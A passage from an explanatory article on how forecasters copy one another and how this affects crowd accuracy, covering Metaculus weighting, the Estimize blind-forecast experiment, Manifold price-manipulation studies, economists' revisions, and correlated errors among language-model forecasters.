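| 20 | 69% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 50 | 96% |

Suppose everyone was at 10%, and members who return after the missed payment all say 30%. The weighted median moves to 30% once thirteen of the hundred have returned, while an unweighted median would need 51. On a busy question with ten updates a day, the weighted median reaches 30% on the second day and the unweighted one on the sixth. On a quiet question with one update a week, the weighted median takes three months and the unweighted one nearly a year. In a crowd of a thousand, the newest 4% or so carry half the weight.

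The weights that speed up the response also make the published number noisier, which makes drift harder to detect. If a hundred people made independent errors, the weighted average would be only as precise as a plain average of about 34 of them.

Metaculus automatically withdraws stale forecasts after a tenth of the question's life. That is about nine days for a question open for three months, but two years for a question about the long-term future that is open for twenty years. On such long questions, limiting the influence of stale forecasts therefore depends mostly on the weights.

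Neither measure corrects for copying. If a hundred members return after the missed payment with a copying weight of 0.8, they all enter 14%, and the median is 14% however the platform weights them. So when a question attracts many new forecasts after public news but its community forecast still drifts for weeks, old forecasts are probably not the reason.

### One famous number in many forecasts

People can also copy a number from outside the platform, such as a well-known scientist's estimate. Suppose a hundred forecasters are asked how many years it will be until the first commercial fusion power plant opens. All of them have read the same interview with a famous physicist, and each gives the physicist's estimate a weight of $a$ and their own research a weight of $1-a$. If all these estimates are equally reliable and have independent errors, then the correlation between any two forecasters'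 final errors is

$$\rho = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}.$$

A weight of 20% leads to a correlation of only 0.06, but a weight of 40% leads to about 0.3.

That correlation, $\rho$, determines the effective number of independent forecasts among $n$ forecasts, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. If each forecast has an error variance of $V$, the variance of the summed errors has $n$ terms of size $V$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $\rho V$, one for each ordered pair of forecasters. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error, $V[1+(n-1)\rho]/n$, which is the same as for an average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent forecasts.

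With $n = 100$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the effective number is $100/30.7$, or about three. Ten forecasters would already be worth 2.7, so the other ninety together add only about half a forecaster. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe how Clemen and Winkler found their equivalent number the same way, by asking how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker with the same uncertainty. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call the result surprising, since one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

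The physicist's estimate also made each final answer more accurate. The group is as accurate as the average of about six estimates that people would have made alone, the same comparison used for the oil analysts.

*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) derives an exact formula for how the accuracy of a simple average improves as the number of forecasters grows. The formula depends only on the average size of their errors and the average dependence between them, so a single correlation works well even though some pairs of forecasters in a real panel think alike and others don't. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the gains shrink sharply as the group gets bigger, as expected.

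A group that shares a source also looks more certain than it should. An error in the physicist's estimate moves all the forecasts in the same direction, so it doesn't add to the disagreement between forecasters, which is what people usually use to judge an average. Suppose each forecast has a typical error of ten years and the correlation is 0.3. The standard deviation of the forecasts around their own average will be about 8.4 years. Someone who assumes independence divides this by $\sqrt{100}$ and concludes that the average has a typical error of 0.84 years, when the correct figure is 5.5 years. If the average forecast is 25 years, the naive 95% range is about 23 to 27 years and the correct one is about 14 to 36.

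Such overconfidence can reduce profits. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a comparison of methods for combining experts' forecasts to decide how much stock to order. Many existing methods were overconfident. A method that allowed for correlation between the experts was more cautious and raised expected profits, in some cases by more than 20%.

Averaged probabilities have the opposite fault, under-confidence, when people have used different evidence. A reader who sees only a hundred similar forecasts can't tell which fault their average has. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see each other's, so visible forecasts make the fault even harder to identify.

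The famous number can also make revisions move together. Suppose the physicist changes her estimate from 25 years to 15, and each of the hundred forecasters gives it a weight of 40%. Each forecaster's own mixture of evidence then falls by four years. If they also enter forecasts on a platform with a copying weight of 0.8, the community forecast falls by 0.8 years in the first week, 0.64 in the second and 0.51 in the third, for a total of 2.7 years after five weeks. Anyone following the platform would see a hundred people move their forecasts earlier for over a month, although only the physicist had learned anything new, and she may not have been on the platform.

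## What happens when the crowd's forecast is hidden or altered?

A chart of a community forecast can't show how much its members copied, because stale forecasts and scattered information produce the same drift. Researchers can get closer to an answer with experiments that hide the crowd's forecast from randomly chosen members, or change the number at random, and measure how much this affects what people do next.

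### Hiding forecasts on Estimize

Estimize is a website where people forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. About a third of its forecasters work in finance, and the others include students and people in the technology industry. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015. Each announcement had a page showing the company's past earnings, the average forecast of Wall Street analysts, the average on Estimize and every individual Estimize forecast. The website recorded which pages people opened, so Da and Huang could tell who had viewed this page for more than five seconds before forecasting. For a typical announcement, 36% of the forecasts came from people who had.

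People who looked stayed closer to the crowd. To measure this, Da and Huang assume that each forecast $f$ is a mixture of a private estimate $y$ and the current average $c$:

$$f = k\,y + (1-k)\,c .$$

Let $h$ be the value of $k$ that would make the forecast most accurate. Then a forecast that differs from the average should miss the truth, on average, by a fraction $1 - h/k$ of that difference. The fraction is zero if people give their own information the right weight and positive if they give it too much. It was 0.42 for people who hadn't looked at the page and 0.15 for people who had. So a forecast ten cents above the average tended to be about four cents too high if its author hadn't looked, and one and a half cents too high if the author had.

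Da and Huang count any weight placed on other people's forecasts as herding. By the stricter definition, the people who looked at the page were following rather than herding, because they still gave their own information about 18% more weight than they should have, though less than they would have given it without looking.

Looking at the crowd's forecast first made individual forecasts more accurate, by about 0.7 cents each, but it made the Estimize average worse. Da and Huang estimate that if everyone looks before forecasting, the average misses by 3.8 cents more than if nobody does. That is a large difference, since the average usually missed by only about three cents. When they split the forecasts for each announcement by whether the person had looked, the average of those who hadn't was closer to the truth 59% of the time. Some of that advantage could be due to group size, since most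 forecasts came from people who hadn't looked, and bigger groups have more accurate averages.

The two groups may also have differed in other ways. People with little information of their own have more reason to look at what others think. So in 2015 Estimize and the researchers ran an experiment in which they hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. These blind users could still see the Wall Street average. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by another user who could see everything. This gave them equal numbers of blind and non-blind forecasts for each of 103 announcements.

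Individual forecasts from people who could see everything were about 0.2 cents more accurate and had an 11% smaller standard deviation. Yet the blind group's average was more accurate in 62 of 103 cases. If the two averages were equally good, the blind group would do at least that well about 2% of the time. Da and Huang report a probability below one in ten thousand, but a simple count of wins doesn't give a value that low.

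In a pilot with 13 companies, Estimize showed blind users the other forecasts as soon as they had entered their own, and let them revise it. The revisions moved forecasts about halfway to the crowd's average. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average after revision for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny, and for Apple the blind average was better by only a hundredth of a cent. Hiding the forecasts didn't reduce the total error in the pilot, because the blind average was better by a total of 3.2 cents across the ten companies and worse by the same total across the two, almost entirely because of the drug company Gilead.

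### How better forecasts can make a worse average

Suppose sixteen people, about as many as forecast a typical announcement on Estimize, give their forecasts one after another. Their private estimates have independent errors with a variance of 1. If they can see the average of the forecasts so far, they weight it equally with their own estimate. The table shows the average results.

| | Nobody sees other forecasts | Everyone sees the average so far |
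|---|---|---|
| Average member's squared error | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Squared error of the group's average | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In each column, the group's squared error is the typical person's squared error minus the variance of the forecasts, by the identity that explains why averaging helps. Seeing the average cuts the typical person's squared error by almost two-thirds. But it cuts the variance by slightly more, so fewer errors cancel and the group's squared error nearly doubles. The average of the sixteen forecasts is then as accurate as the average of eight or nine independent ones.

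The order of the forecasts causes much of the damage, because the first person's estimate influences every later one. It makes up 28% of the final average, compared with 6% when nobody sees earlier forecasts. The same problem seems to occur on Estimize, where an early error was more likely to remain in the final average when more of the people who forecast in the last few days had looked at the page.

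Da and Huang suggest that overconfidence limits this damage, much as reluctance to take advice protected the group of oil analysts. They also suggest that overconfidence may be one reason the Estimize average was more accurate than Wall Street's.

### Influential users and the switch to blind forecasts

Da and Huang measured users' influence by applying PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to records of who looked at whose forecasts. Looking at a company's page pulled users' forecasts further towards the average when many influential users had already made theirs. When influential users' early forecasts were above the average, the average tended to rise in the last days before the announcement.

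This doesn't have to be copying, since influential users may hear news earlier than others. To separate the two, Da and Huang looked at share prices. When a company's shares did badly, the Estimize average became more accurate if influential users lowered their forecasts and less accurate if they raised them. The latter is what would happen if others had copied a mistake. The differences were only fractions of a cent, and the researchers found no clear effect when shares did well. It is also uncertain whether influential users deserved their influence. A user's past accuracy didn't predict their PageRank, although elsewhere in the paper Da and Huang describe influential users as more accurate.

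Estimize found the experiment convincing. *Research on the wisdom of crowds*, a WashU news article about the study, quotes the company's blog as saying, "We were floored by the results." In November 2015 Estimize began hiding everyone else's forecasts from users until they had entered their own. The Estimize average had been more accurate than the Wall Street average for 57% of announcements before the experiment, and this rose to 64% in the year after the switch, for the same companies and the same quarters of the year.

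The improvement was about nine percentage points for announcements with up to ten forecasts and about four for those with more than thirty, though the four-point improvement could have been due to chance. Unlike the experiment, this analysis compared two periods, so changes in who used Estimize or in how well Wall Street analysts forecast may have contributed.

### Changing market prices at random

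Market traders always see the current price, so researchers can't easily hide it, but they can move it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, did this on Manifold, where members trade in a play currency that they could at the time turn into donations to charity. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought Yes shares in one group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought No shares in another until it fell by five, and left the third alone. Many of the markets were about politics, war or AI, and on average 27 people had traded in each.

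The purchases created a ten-point gap between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. Since Rasooly and Rozzi chose the groups at random, the gap would have disappeared if prices reflected only evidence about the events. The middle column shows the gap that remained. The last column shows what the gap would have been if prices had followed the copying equation, with a quarter of the remaining gap closing each week.

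| Time since the purchases | Actual gap (points) | Gap if a quarter closed every week |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 0.8 |

After the first week, the correction almost stopped, possibly because a few busy markets recovered quickly while the rest hardly moved, or because traders came to accept the new prices. After 60 days, the gap was 5.9 points if we leave out the 46 markets that had already resolved, so a typical five-point push still had an effect of about three points.

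Busier markets did correct themselves faster.

| Feature of the market | Share of the gap closed in a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Number of comments at or above the median | 31% | 16% |
| Total trading volume at or above the median | 31% | 19% |

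Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the one in the last row could easily be chance. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so a market on a question that is also on Metaculus may recover faster for some other reason, such as a better-known topic.

The researchers repeated the experiment in the winter of 2024–25 on 110 Manifold markets whose currency people could exchange for US dollars. This time they moved prices by four points. The gap between the Yes and No groups started at eight points and narrowed, but the Yes group's average price was still higher on each of the six following days. Among markets with trades in the previous 24 hours, 43% of the gap closed, compared with 51% in the original experiment. The sample was too small to tell whether real money makes traders correct prices faster or slower.

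An older racetrack experiment, reported by the economist Colin Camerer in 1998, had a very different result. Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses, and the effect of his bets on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. But he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi's purchases stayed in place.

### Did the traders learn from a meaningless price?

The effect may have lasted because traders treated the new price as evidence. In some of Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders combine the price with their own probability, as in the copying model. If they give the price all the weight, a random change in it is permanent.

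But prices may also fail to recover when traders give the price no weight. In a simulated market with eleven such traders, the price returned only about 40% of the way to its old level. The traders had limited money and disliked risk, so even those who were sure the price was wrong didn't bet enough to restore it. Real traders may not have noticed the change, or may not have cared about a profit of a few cents. Markets with a matching Metaculus question recovered faster, which is better evidence that traders learn from the price, because those who can look up another forecast have less need to rely on it. Even so, a difference at least that large would occur about 10% of the time if there were no real effect.

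Learning from a meaningless price also wouldn't prove that the traders were irrational. Suppose Ines sees a price rise from 40% to 45% although she has read no news. She doesn't know that two economists have just moved it at random. In her experience, 58% of such jumps come from people who know something and move the price to the right level, while the other 42% mean nothing. Her best estimate is then

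$$40\% + 0.58 \times 5\% = 42.9\% ,$$

which is about where a market would end up if it kept three-fifths of the change. Ines will be wrong on average about the economists' purchases, but right on average about all the jumps she sees. To show that traders learn too much from prices, researchers would have to find that prices also tend to fall back after ordinary jumps.

### When seeing others helps a group

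Results from Estimize suggest that forecasters should work alone, but laboratory results are more mixed. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. They worked in groups of twelve, answered each question five times, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest.

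When students could see others' answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident. The group's error fell slightly, but the range of answers became a less reliable guide to the truth. The right number was more often near the edge of the twelve estimates or outside them, so somebody who consulted the group would have seen close agreement around a wrong number.

The distribution of the first guesses helps explain why the error fell. The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 km long. The students' median first guess was 300 km, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 1,959 km. Anyone who moved from a low guess towards the mean was therefore likely to get closer to the truth.

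Suppose five people guess that a jar holds 100, 200, 300, 400 and 4,000 sweets. The median is 300 and the mean is 1,000. If they all see the mean and move halfway towards it, their guesses become 550, 600, 650, 700 and 2,500. The mean is still 1,000, but the median has risen to 650, which is closer to the truth if the jar holds 700 sweets and much further from it if the jar holds 250. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) reports simulations in which the same amount of influence made a group more or less accurate depending on where its guesses started.

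The group's mean can improve too, if people who are further from the truth revise their guesses more. Suppose the right answer is 100, Ada guesses 90 and Bruno guesses 30. Ada is confident and moves a tenth of the way towards Bruno's guess, to 84. Bruno is unsure and moves halfway towards Ada's, to 60. Their mean rises from 60 to 72.

Joshua Becker and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment with 1,360 people, published in 2017 and included in Becker's *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018). Groups of 40 people estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, then revised their estimates twice. In some groups, everyone saw the average answer of the same number of people. In others, one person in the middle of the network had far more connections than anyone else. The evenly connected groups became more accurate after seeing each other's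 answers. The centralised groups were as likely to get worse as to get better, because the result depended on whether the person in the middle was right. Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement this theory predicts.

### Why extra influence for one person can sometimes help

A central person isn't always harmful. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants, including those in Zurich and Becker's. In their model, a group's final answer is

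$$\omega\,a_1 + (1-\omega)\,\bar a ,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the first guesses, $a_1$ is the guess of one influential person and $\omega$ is that person's extra influence. They found that centralised influence tended to help when the first guesses included a few extremely high ones, and tended to hurt when the guesses were spread more evenly around the middle.

To see why, suppose the right answer is 100. Nine people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000, so the average is 1,090. Now give a randomly chosen person an extra influence of one third, which moves the group's answer a third of the way toward that person's guess. There is a 90% chance that the person guessed 100, which improves the answer to 760, and a 10% chance that they guessed 10,000, which worsens it to 4,060. The group usually gets closer to the truth, but its average error is still 990, because $0.9 \times 660 + 0.1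 \times 3{,}960 = 990$. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts how often the group gets closer, not by how much.

This benefit is likely to be smaller on a forecasting platform. Probabilities can't go above 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, and a median like Metaculus's isn't affected by how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. The benefit could be larger if a platform publishes a mean for questions about dates or quantities, where a few people may give answers many times larger than everyone else's.

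These experiments also differ from ordinary forecasting in their timing. In all four, everyone made a first guess before seeing anyone else's, so the group started with every member's independent view. On Estimize before the switch, people could see others' forecasts first, and some private information never reached the website. Frey and van de Rijt (2021) found that groups whose members voted one after another did worse when they could see earlier votes, because early mistakes spread to later voters.

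Seeing other people's forecasts is therefore most likely to help a group if its members form their own estimates first, nobody has far more influence than the others, and the people who know least are the most willing to revise. It does the most harm when people see early forecasts before thinking about the question, especially if a few forecasters attract most of the attention.

### Language models that see the crowd's forecast

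In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues showed two large language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. Both models became more accurate, by between 17% and 28%, but their revised forecasts were still less accurate than a plain average of the human and model forecasts.

Those models are now very old, and later studies have addressed somewhat different questions. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested how well models could predict which way forecasts would move after news. Adding the current human forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference. If the human forecast already reflects the available evidence, it shouldn't indicate which way the next revision will go, although it could still help a model judge how much of the news the crowd had already taken into account.

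Models can also follow each other. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate but didn't help groups of copies of the same model. It also describes an experiment in which models herded less and made more substantial revisions when each had a different part of the evidence. This fits the theory of scattered information, since forecasters who have all read the same articles have less to learn from each other. But *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that giving models more contextual information didn't affect their accuracy.

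Schoenegger and colleagues also found that a crowd of twelve models was about as accurate as a human crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), however, found that the average forecast of a group of models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market (lower is better). The paper attributes the difference to the human forecasters. Those in the earlier study were volunteers who each forecast at a single point in time, whereas market traders keep responding to each other's trades. This suggests that seeing others' trades can help, but it isn't a clean test, because the traders may also have known more about the questions.

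### Many people who consult the same few models

A popular language model can affect a crowd the same way the famous physicist did. If a hundred people each gave the same model a weight of 40%, and the model was as reliable as each of them, their average would again be only as accurate as about six independent estimates.

Using several different models would help if their errors were independent. If the hundred people were divided evenly among three such models, their average forecast would be about as accurate as the average of 18 independent estimates. But if the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77, it would be only about as accurate as the average of seven.

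Spiro (2026) measured that correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and it hardly changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for the effective number of independent forecasts, the three models together count as about 1.2.

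Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that are typical for people, and concludes that the models share the same biases. The size of the correlation alone doesn't show that. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so any two forecasters who can't foresee the outcome will have similar errors. If two people forecast coin tosses by independently writing down 40% or 60% at random, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, although they share no bias. A fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same questions. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

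Much stronger models have since replaced these three, but the problem may remain. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research showing that frontier models' forecasts can still be highly correlated, so the most accurate models don't necessarily make the best group. For example, if a model has an error variance of 1, averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate model lowers the variance only to 0.9 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Using a less accurate model instead, with a variance of 1.5 but uncorrelated errors, lowers it to about 0.63.

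Correlated models make a human crowd's forecast worse only if people follow them. The survey of AI forecasting agents describes an experiment in which access to an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant was instructed to be overconfident. As on Estimize, though, more accurate individual forecasts don't guarantee a more accurate average.

Spiro looked for signs that models had influenced Metaculus after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Spiro compared community forecasts on 179 questions open at the time, before the launch and again in February 2023 or soon after. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but they had also moved towards the truth, which could explain the pattern without any copying. After Spiro adjusted for this, the community forecast rose by an extra 0.2 points when the models' forecast was ten points above it (95%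 confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

This doesn't rule out a small influence, because a study of this size would detect an effect of the estimated size only about a quarter of the time. Spiro also had to use forecasts from later models in place of those from the models people could consult in early 2023. Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find such copying, because its members would usually have done worse by following a model. On the full set of questions, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084, while the best of the three models scored 0.161.

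## Do platforms and expert panels revise in predictable directions?

Most crowds have never been studied in experiments, so the only evidence about them is the record of what they forecast and when. If a crowd reacts slowly to news, its past revisions should help predict its next revision or its remaining error. Researchers have looked for such patterns on forecasting platforms, in surveys of economists and among stock analysts. Physicists' repeated measurements of the same constants allow a similar check.

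### Momentum on Metaculus

A steadily falling forecast about the war in Ukraine puzzled Scott Alexander. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether such runs are typical, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It found that a rise in the community forecast on one day generally made a fall more likely the next day.

The post's author attributed this to noise. Daily changes reversed most often on questions with few forecasters, where one person joining can shift the median. On the questions with the most forecasters, the correlation between one day's change and the next was slightly positive, perhaps 0.1, which the author estimated by eye from a chart. There was no momentum over two days. The author had to work hard to find the one-day correlation and wasn't convinced it was real.

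Noise can hide copying, so the one-day result is weak evidence by itself, and the two-day result is more useful. If members gave yesterday's community forecast 80% of the weight, and there was just enough noise to bring the one-day correlation down to 0.1, the two-day correlation would still be about 0.3 or higher. The author found no two-day correlation close to that, so forecasts on Metaculus's most popular questions probably don't take many days to reflect news.

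Slow drift on long questions is much harder to detect. For example, news might justify lowering the forecast that something will happen by 2040 by 20 points, but the forecast might take two years to fall that far, at less than 0.03 points a day. If it also moves by about a point a day as people come and go, the drift adds less than 0.001 to the correlation between daily changes. Following a thousand such questions for a year wouldn't be enough to detect that, even though each forecast would be too high by an average of ten points over the two years.

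Finding this kind of drift requires comparing changes over months, and a question that stays open for five years has only 20 quarterly changes. Adding more questions on the same subject helps less than it seems to, because the same news moves all their forecasts.

Such a test should also use probabilities rather than log-odds, an issue raised in the post's comments. In the earlier example, where a forecast of 80% would either rise to 85% or fall to 60%, the expected change is zero in probability but +0.08 in log-odds, so a forecaster who made no mistakes would appear to drift on the log-odds scale.

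### Do forecasts bunch around the displayed number?

If people copy the median, forecasts should cluster around it. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, by volunteer Charles Dillon, looked for this on questions lasting less than a year by measuring the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the forecasts) as more people forecast on each question.

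| Number of forecasters | Interquartile range (points) | Average change in the median since the previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6 | |
| 4 | 22.2 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 21.1 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 20.5 | 7.2 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 7.4 |

After the first few forecasts, the range hardly changed. If a quarter of the 24 people who made forecasts 9 through 32 had copied the median, the range would have shrunk from 21 points to about 16. The median also kept moving. If the newcomers' opinions had been independent and scattered around a fixed value, the median's last change in the table would have been about four points, and copying would have made it smaller. The direction of one change didn't predict the direction of the next.

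However, Dillon notes that the range would also stay the same if an equal share of people copied at every stage. Dillon had no individual forecasts, and Metaculus had kept only some of the old medians. The analysis covered only the first quarter of each question's life, to avoid periods when news arrived, so it can't show how quickly the crowd responds to news. It also left out questions lasting more than a year, because Dillon had previously found Metaculus's forecasts on those poorly calibrated.

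Accuracy doesn't show whether forecasters copy one another either. On questions that eventually attracted between 32 and 90 people, the average Brier score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. A crowd gains less from each new member even when the members' errors are independent, so the smaller improvement from eight to 32 isn't necessarily due to copying.

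Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues ran their own forecasting platform and recorded what people clicked on, so they could observe copying more directly (*Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, 2020). In 2019, 547 paid workers made over 56,000 forecasts there about geopolitical events. Once a question had ten forecasts, anyone could open a chart of the crowd's average. The researchers looked for people who opened the chart and then entered exactly the probabilities it showed.

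They sorted the workers into four groups by their patterns of clicking. The average worker pasted 3.6% of forecasts in the group that pasted the most and 2.5% in the groups that pasted the least. The groups' Brier scores were almost identical. A pasted forecast scores as well as the crowd's average, so a platform can't use bad scores to identify people who copy.

These rates are low, but exact copying is only the most visible form of herding. In the airline example, every member gave the community forecast 80% of the weight without copying it exactly. Paid workers with a weekly quota of questions may also behave differently from volunteers competing on a leaderboard.

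### How far economists lag behind the news

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that Coibion and Gorodnichenko used revisions of the average inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters to predict its remaining error, and found a coefficient of 1.2. When the average forecast for the coming year rose by one point, actual inflation turned out, on average, to be 1.2 points higher than the revised forecast.

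In the copying equation this coefficient equals $w/(1-w)$, so the weight on last quarter's forecast is $1.2/2.2$, or 55%. News that should raise the forecast by one point raises it by 0.45 points in the first quarter, 0.70 in total after two quarters, and 0.91 after a year. If the lag arises because people update only occasionally, the average forecaster updates every 2.2 quarters, or roughly six and a half months. Across 13 economic variables the average coefficient was about 0.7, which implies an update every five months.

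But Bordalo and colleagues report that only 5% of panel members left their inflation forecasts unchanged in an average quarter. If infrequent updating explained the whole lag, about 55% would have done so. Some members may make small adjustments without really reconsidering, but the difference still suggests that most of the lag has another cause.

The members didn't consistently move together either. In 78% of quarters, fewer than four-fifths of them revised their inflation forecasts in the same direction. This is consistent with the noisy-information model, in which members notice different things. Copying is still possible, since members can see the previous survey's average before they answer the next one.

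*The Formation of Expectations, Inflation, and the Phillips Curve* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar, 2018) describes how American households and the Federal Reserve policymakers who set interest rates respond slowly to news, as professional forecasters do. It also cites evidence that the lag shrinks in recessions. Similarly, Keppo and Satopää's estimate of herding among share-price forecasters fell during the 2007–2008 crisis. People may pay more attention to news when the economy is in trouble, which could explain both results.

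A single coefficient also hides differences by size of revision and over time. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) found that small and moderate revisions to company sales forecasts tended not to go far enough, whereas very large ones went too far. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) reports that economic expectations can respond too little at first and too much later. The copying equation can't produce that pattern after a single piece of news, because the forecast approaches the level the evidence supports and never passes it. The paper suggests that people extrapolate, expecting recent changes to continue.

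### How individuals can overreact while their average underreacts

Bordalo and colleagues applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test to individual forecasts as well as averages. They used 22 sets of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of large financial institutions. In the table, a positive number means that revisions tended to be too small, and a negative number that they tended to be too large.

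| What people were forecasting | Average forecast | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, not adjusted for inflation | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.02 | −0.19 |

The average forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22 sets, while individual forecasters overreacted in 14. Some estimates were too close to zero to establish the direction, but the overall contrast was clear.

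To see how both can be true, suppose ten economists forecast how many jobs a town will gain next month. The town has ten factories. Each factory is equally likely to add or cut 100 jobs, and each economist has phoned a different factory to learn its plans. An economist who hears about 100 new jobs should forecast a gain of 100, because the expected change at the other nine factories is zero. But the economists all overreact by half, forecasting a gain or loss of 150.

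Anyone who forecasts a gain of 150 is on average 50 too high, so the coefficient for individuals is −50/150, or about −0.33. If seven factories are hiring and three are cutting, the town will gain 400 jobs, but the average forecast is only 60. The average is too low because each economist knows nothing about the other nine factories, even though each overreacts to the one phone call they made.

Bordalo and colleagues add overreaction to the noisy-information model. Forecasters move $(1+\theta)G$ of the way towards their readings instead of the correct fraction $G$, where $\theta$ measures their overreaction. The average still moves too little as long as

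$$(1+\theta)\,G < 1 .$$

The researchers estimate that $\theta$ is about 0.5. The average would then overreact only if $G$ were above two-thirds, which would require quite reliable readings. The average can overreact more easily when forecasters share public information, because their errors no longer cancel. This may be why the average forecast of the ten-year Treasury yield shows no lag, since everyone can see the current yield.

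Random mistakes could make people appear to overreact. Someone who means to raise a forecast from 3.0% to 3.2% but types 3.4% has revised too much, and the forecast will probably turn out too high. To avoid this problem, Bordalo and colleagues used revisions to forecasts for one date to predict errors in forecasts for another, and they still found overreaction.

A wish to stay near the consensus can't explain why individuals overreact, because it would make them underreact. When the researchers adjusted for how far each person had been from the previous consensus, the overreaction often looked stronger. Some forecasters may therefore feel a pull towards the consensus that their overreaction to other news partly hides.

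*Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, contrasts the finding that individuals overreact with work by the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer, in which they respond to news too gradually. According to Bordalo and colleagues, Fuhrer also found that a forecaster's distance above or below the consensus helps predict a later revision in the opposite direction. This looks like herding, but researchers have found it very hard to distinguish herding from other behaviour.

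### Why close agreement isn't proof of herding

Guedj and Bouchaud (2018), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, studied analysts' forecasts of company earnings between 1987 and 2004. The error of the average forecast was typically three to ten times as large as the differences between analysts' forecasts. They argue that only copying can explain this, because if the available information was so poor, analysts working independently should have disagreed about as much as they erred.

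But analysts can make the same error without copying. Suppose eleven analysts independently expect a toymaker to earn about $2.00 a share, all within five cents of that figure. Then its main factory burns down and it earns $1.50. Their error is many times their disagreement because none of them could have foreseen the fire. With eleven analysts, an error three times as large as the disagreement implies a correlation of 0.90 between their errors, and an error ten times as large implies 0.99. Either copying or unforeseeable events could produce correlations that high.

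Guedj and Bouchaud also found that the analysts' forecasts made nearly a year ahead were no more accurate than assuming earnings wouldn't change. This suggests that much of what determined earnings was unknown to everyone, which may help explain the analysts' shared errors. The experiment on Estimize gives much better evidence that seeing other forecasts affects people who predict earnings, because it varied what they saw.

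### A test for herding and why it can mislead

In *Who Herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) devised a test for herding that allows for shared surprises. Suppose Marta thinks a euro is equally likely to be worth more or less than $1.20 in six months, and the published consensus is $1.10. If she reports $1.20, she has a 50% chance of being too high. If she herds toward the consensus and reports $1.15, the chance is below 50% (31% if her typical error is ten cents). If she exaggerates her difference from it and reports $1.25, the chance is above 50% (69% with the same typical error).

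The test therefore measures how often forecasts above the consensus turned out too high and how often those below it turned out too low, then averages the two percentages. An average under 50% suggests herding, and one over 50% suggests anti-herding. Averaging removes the effect of a shared surprise. If the euro unexpectedly slumps, forecasts above the consensus might be too high 80% of the time and those below it too low only 20% of the time, which still averages 50%.

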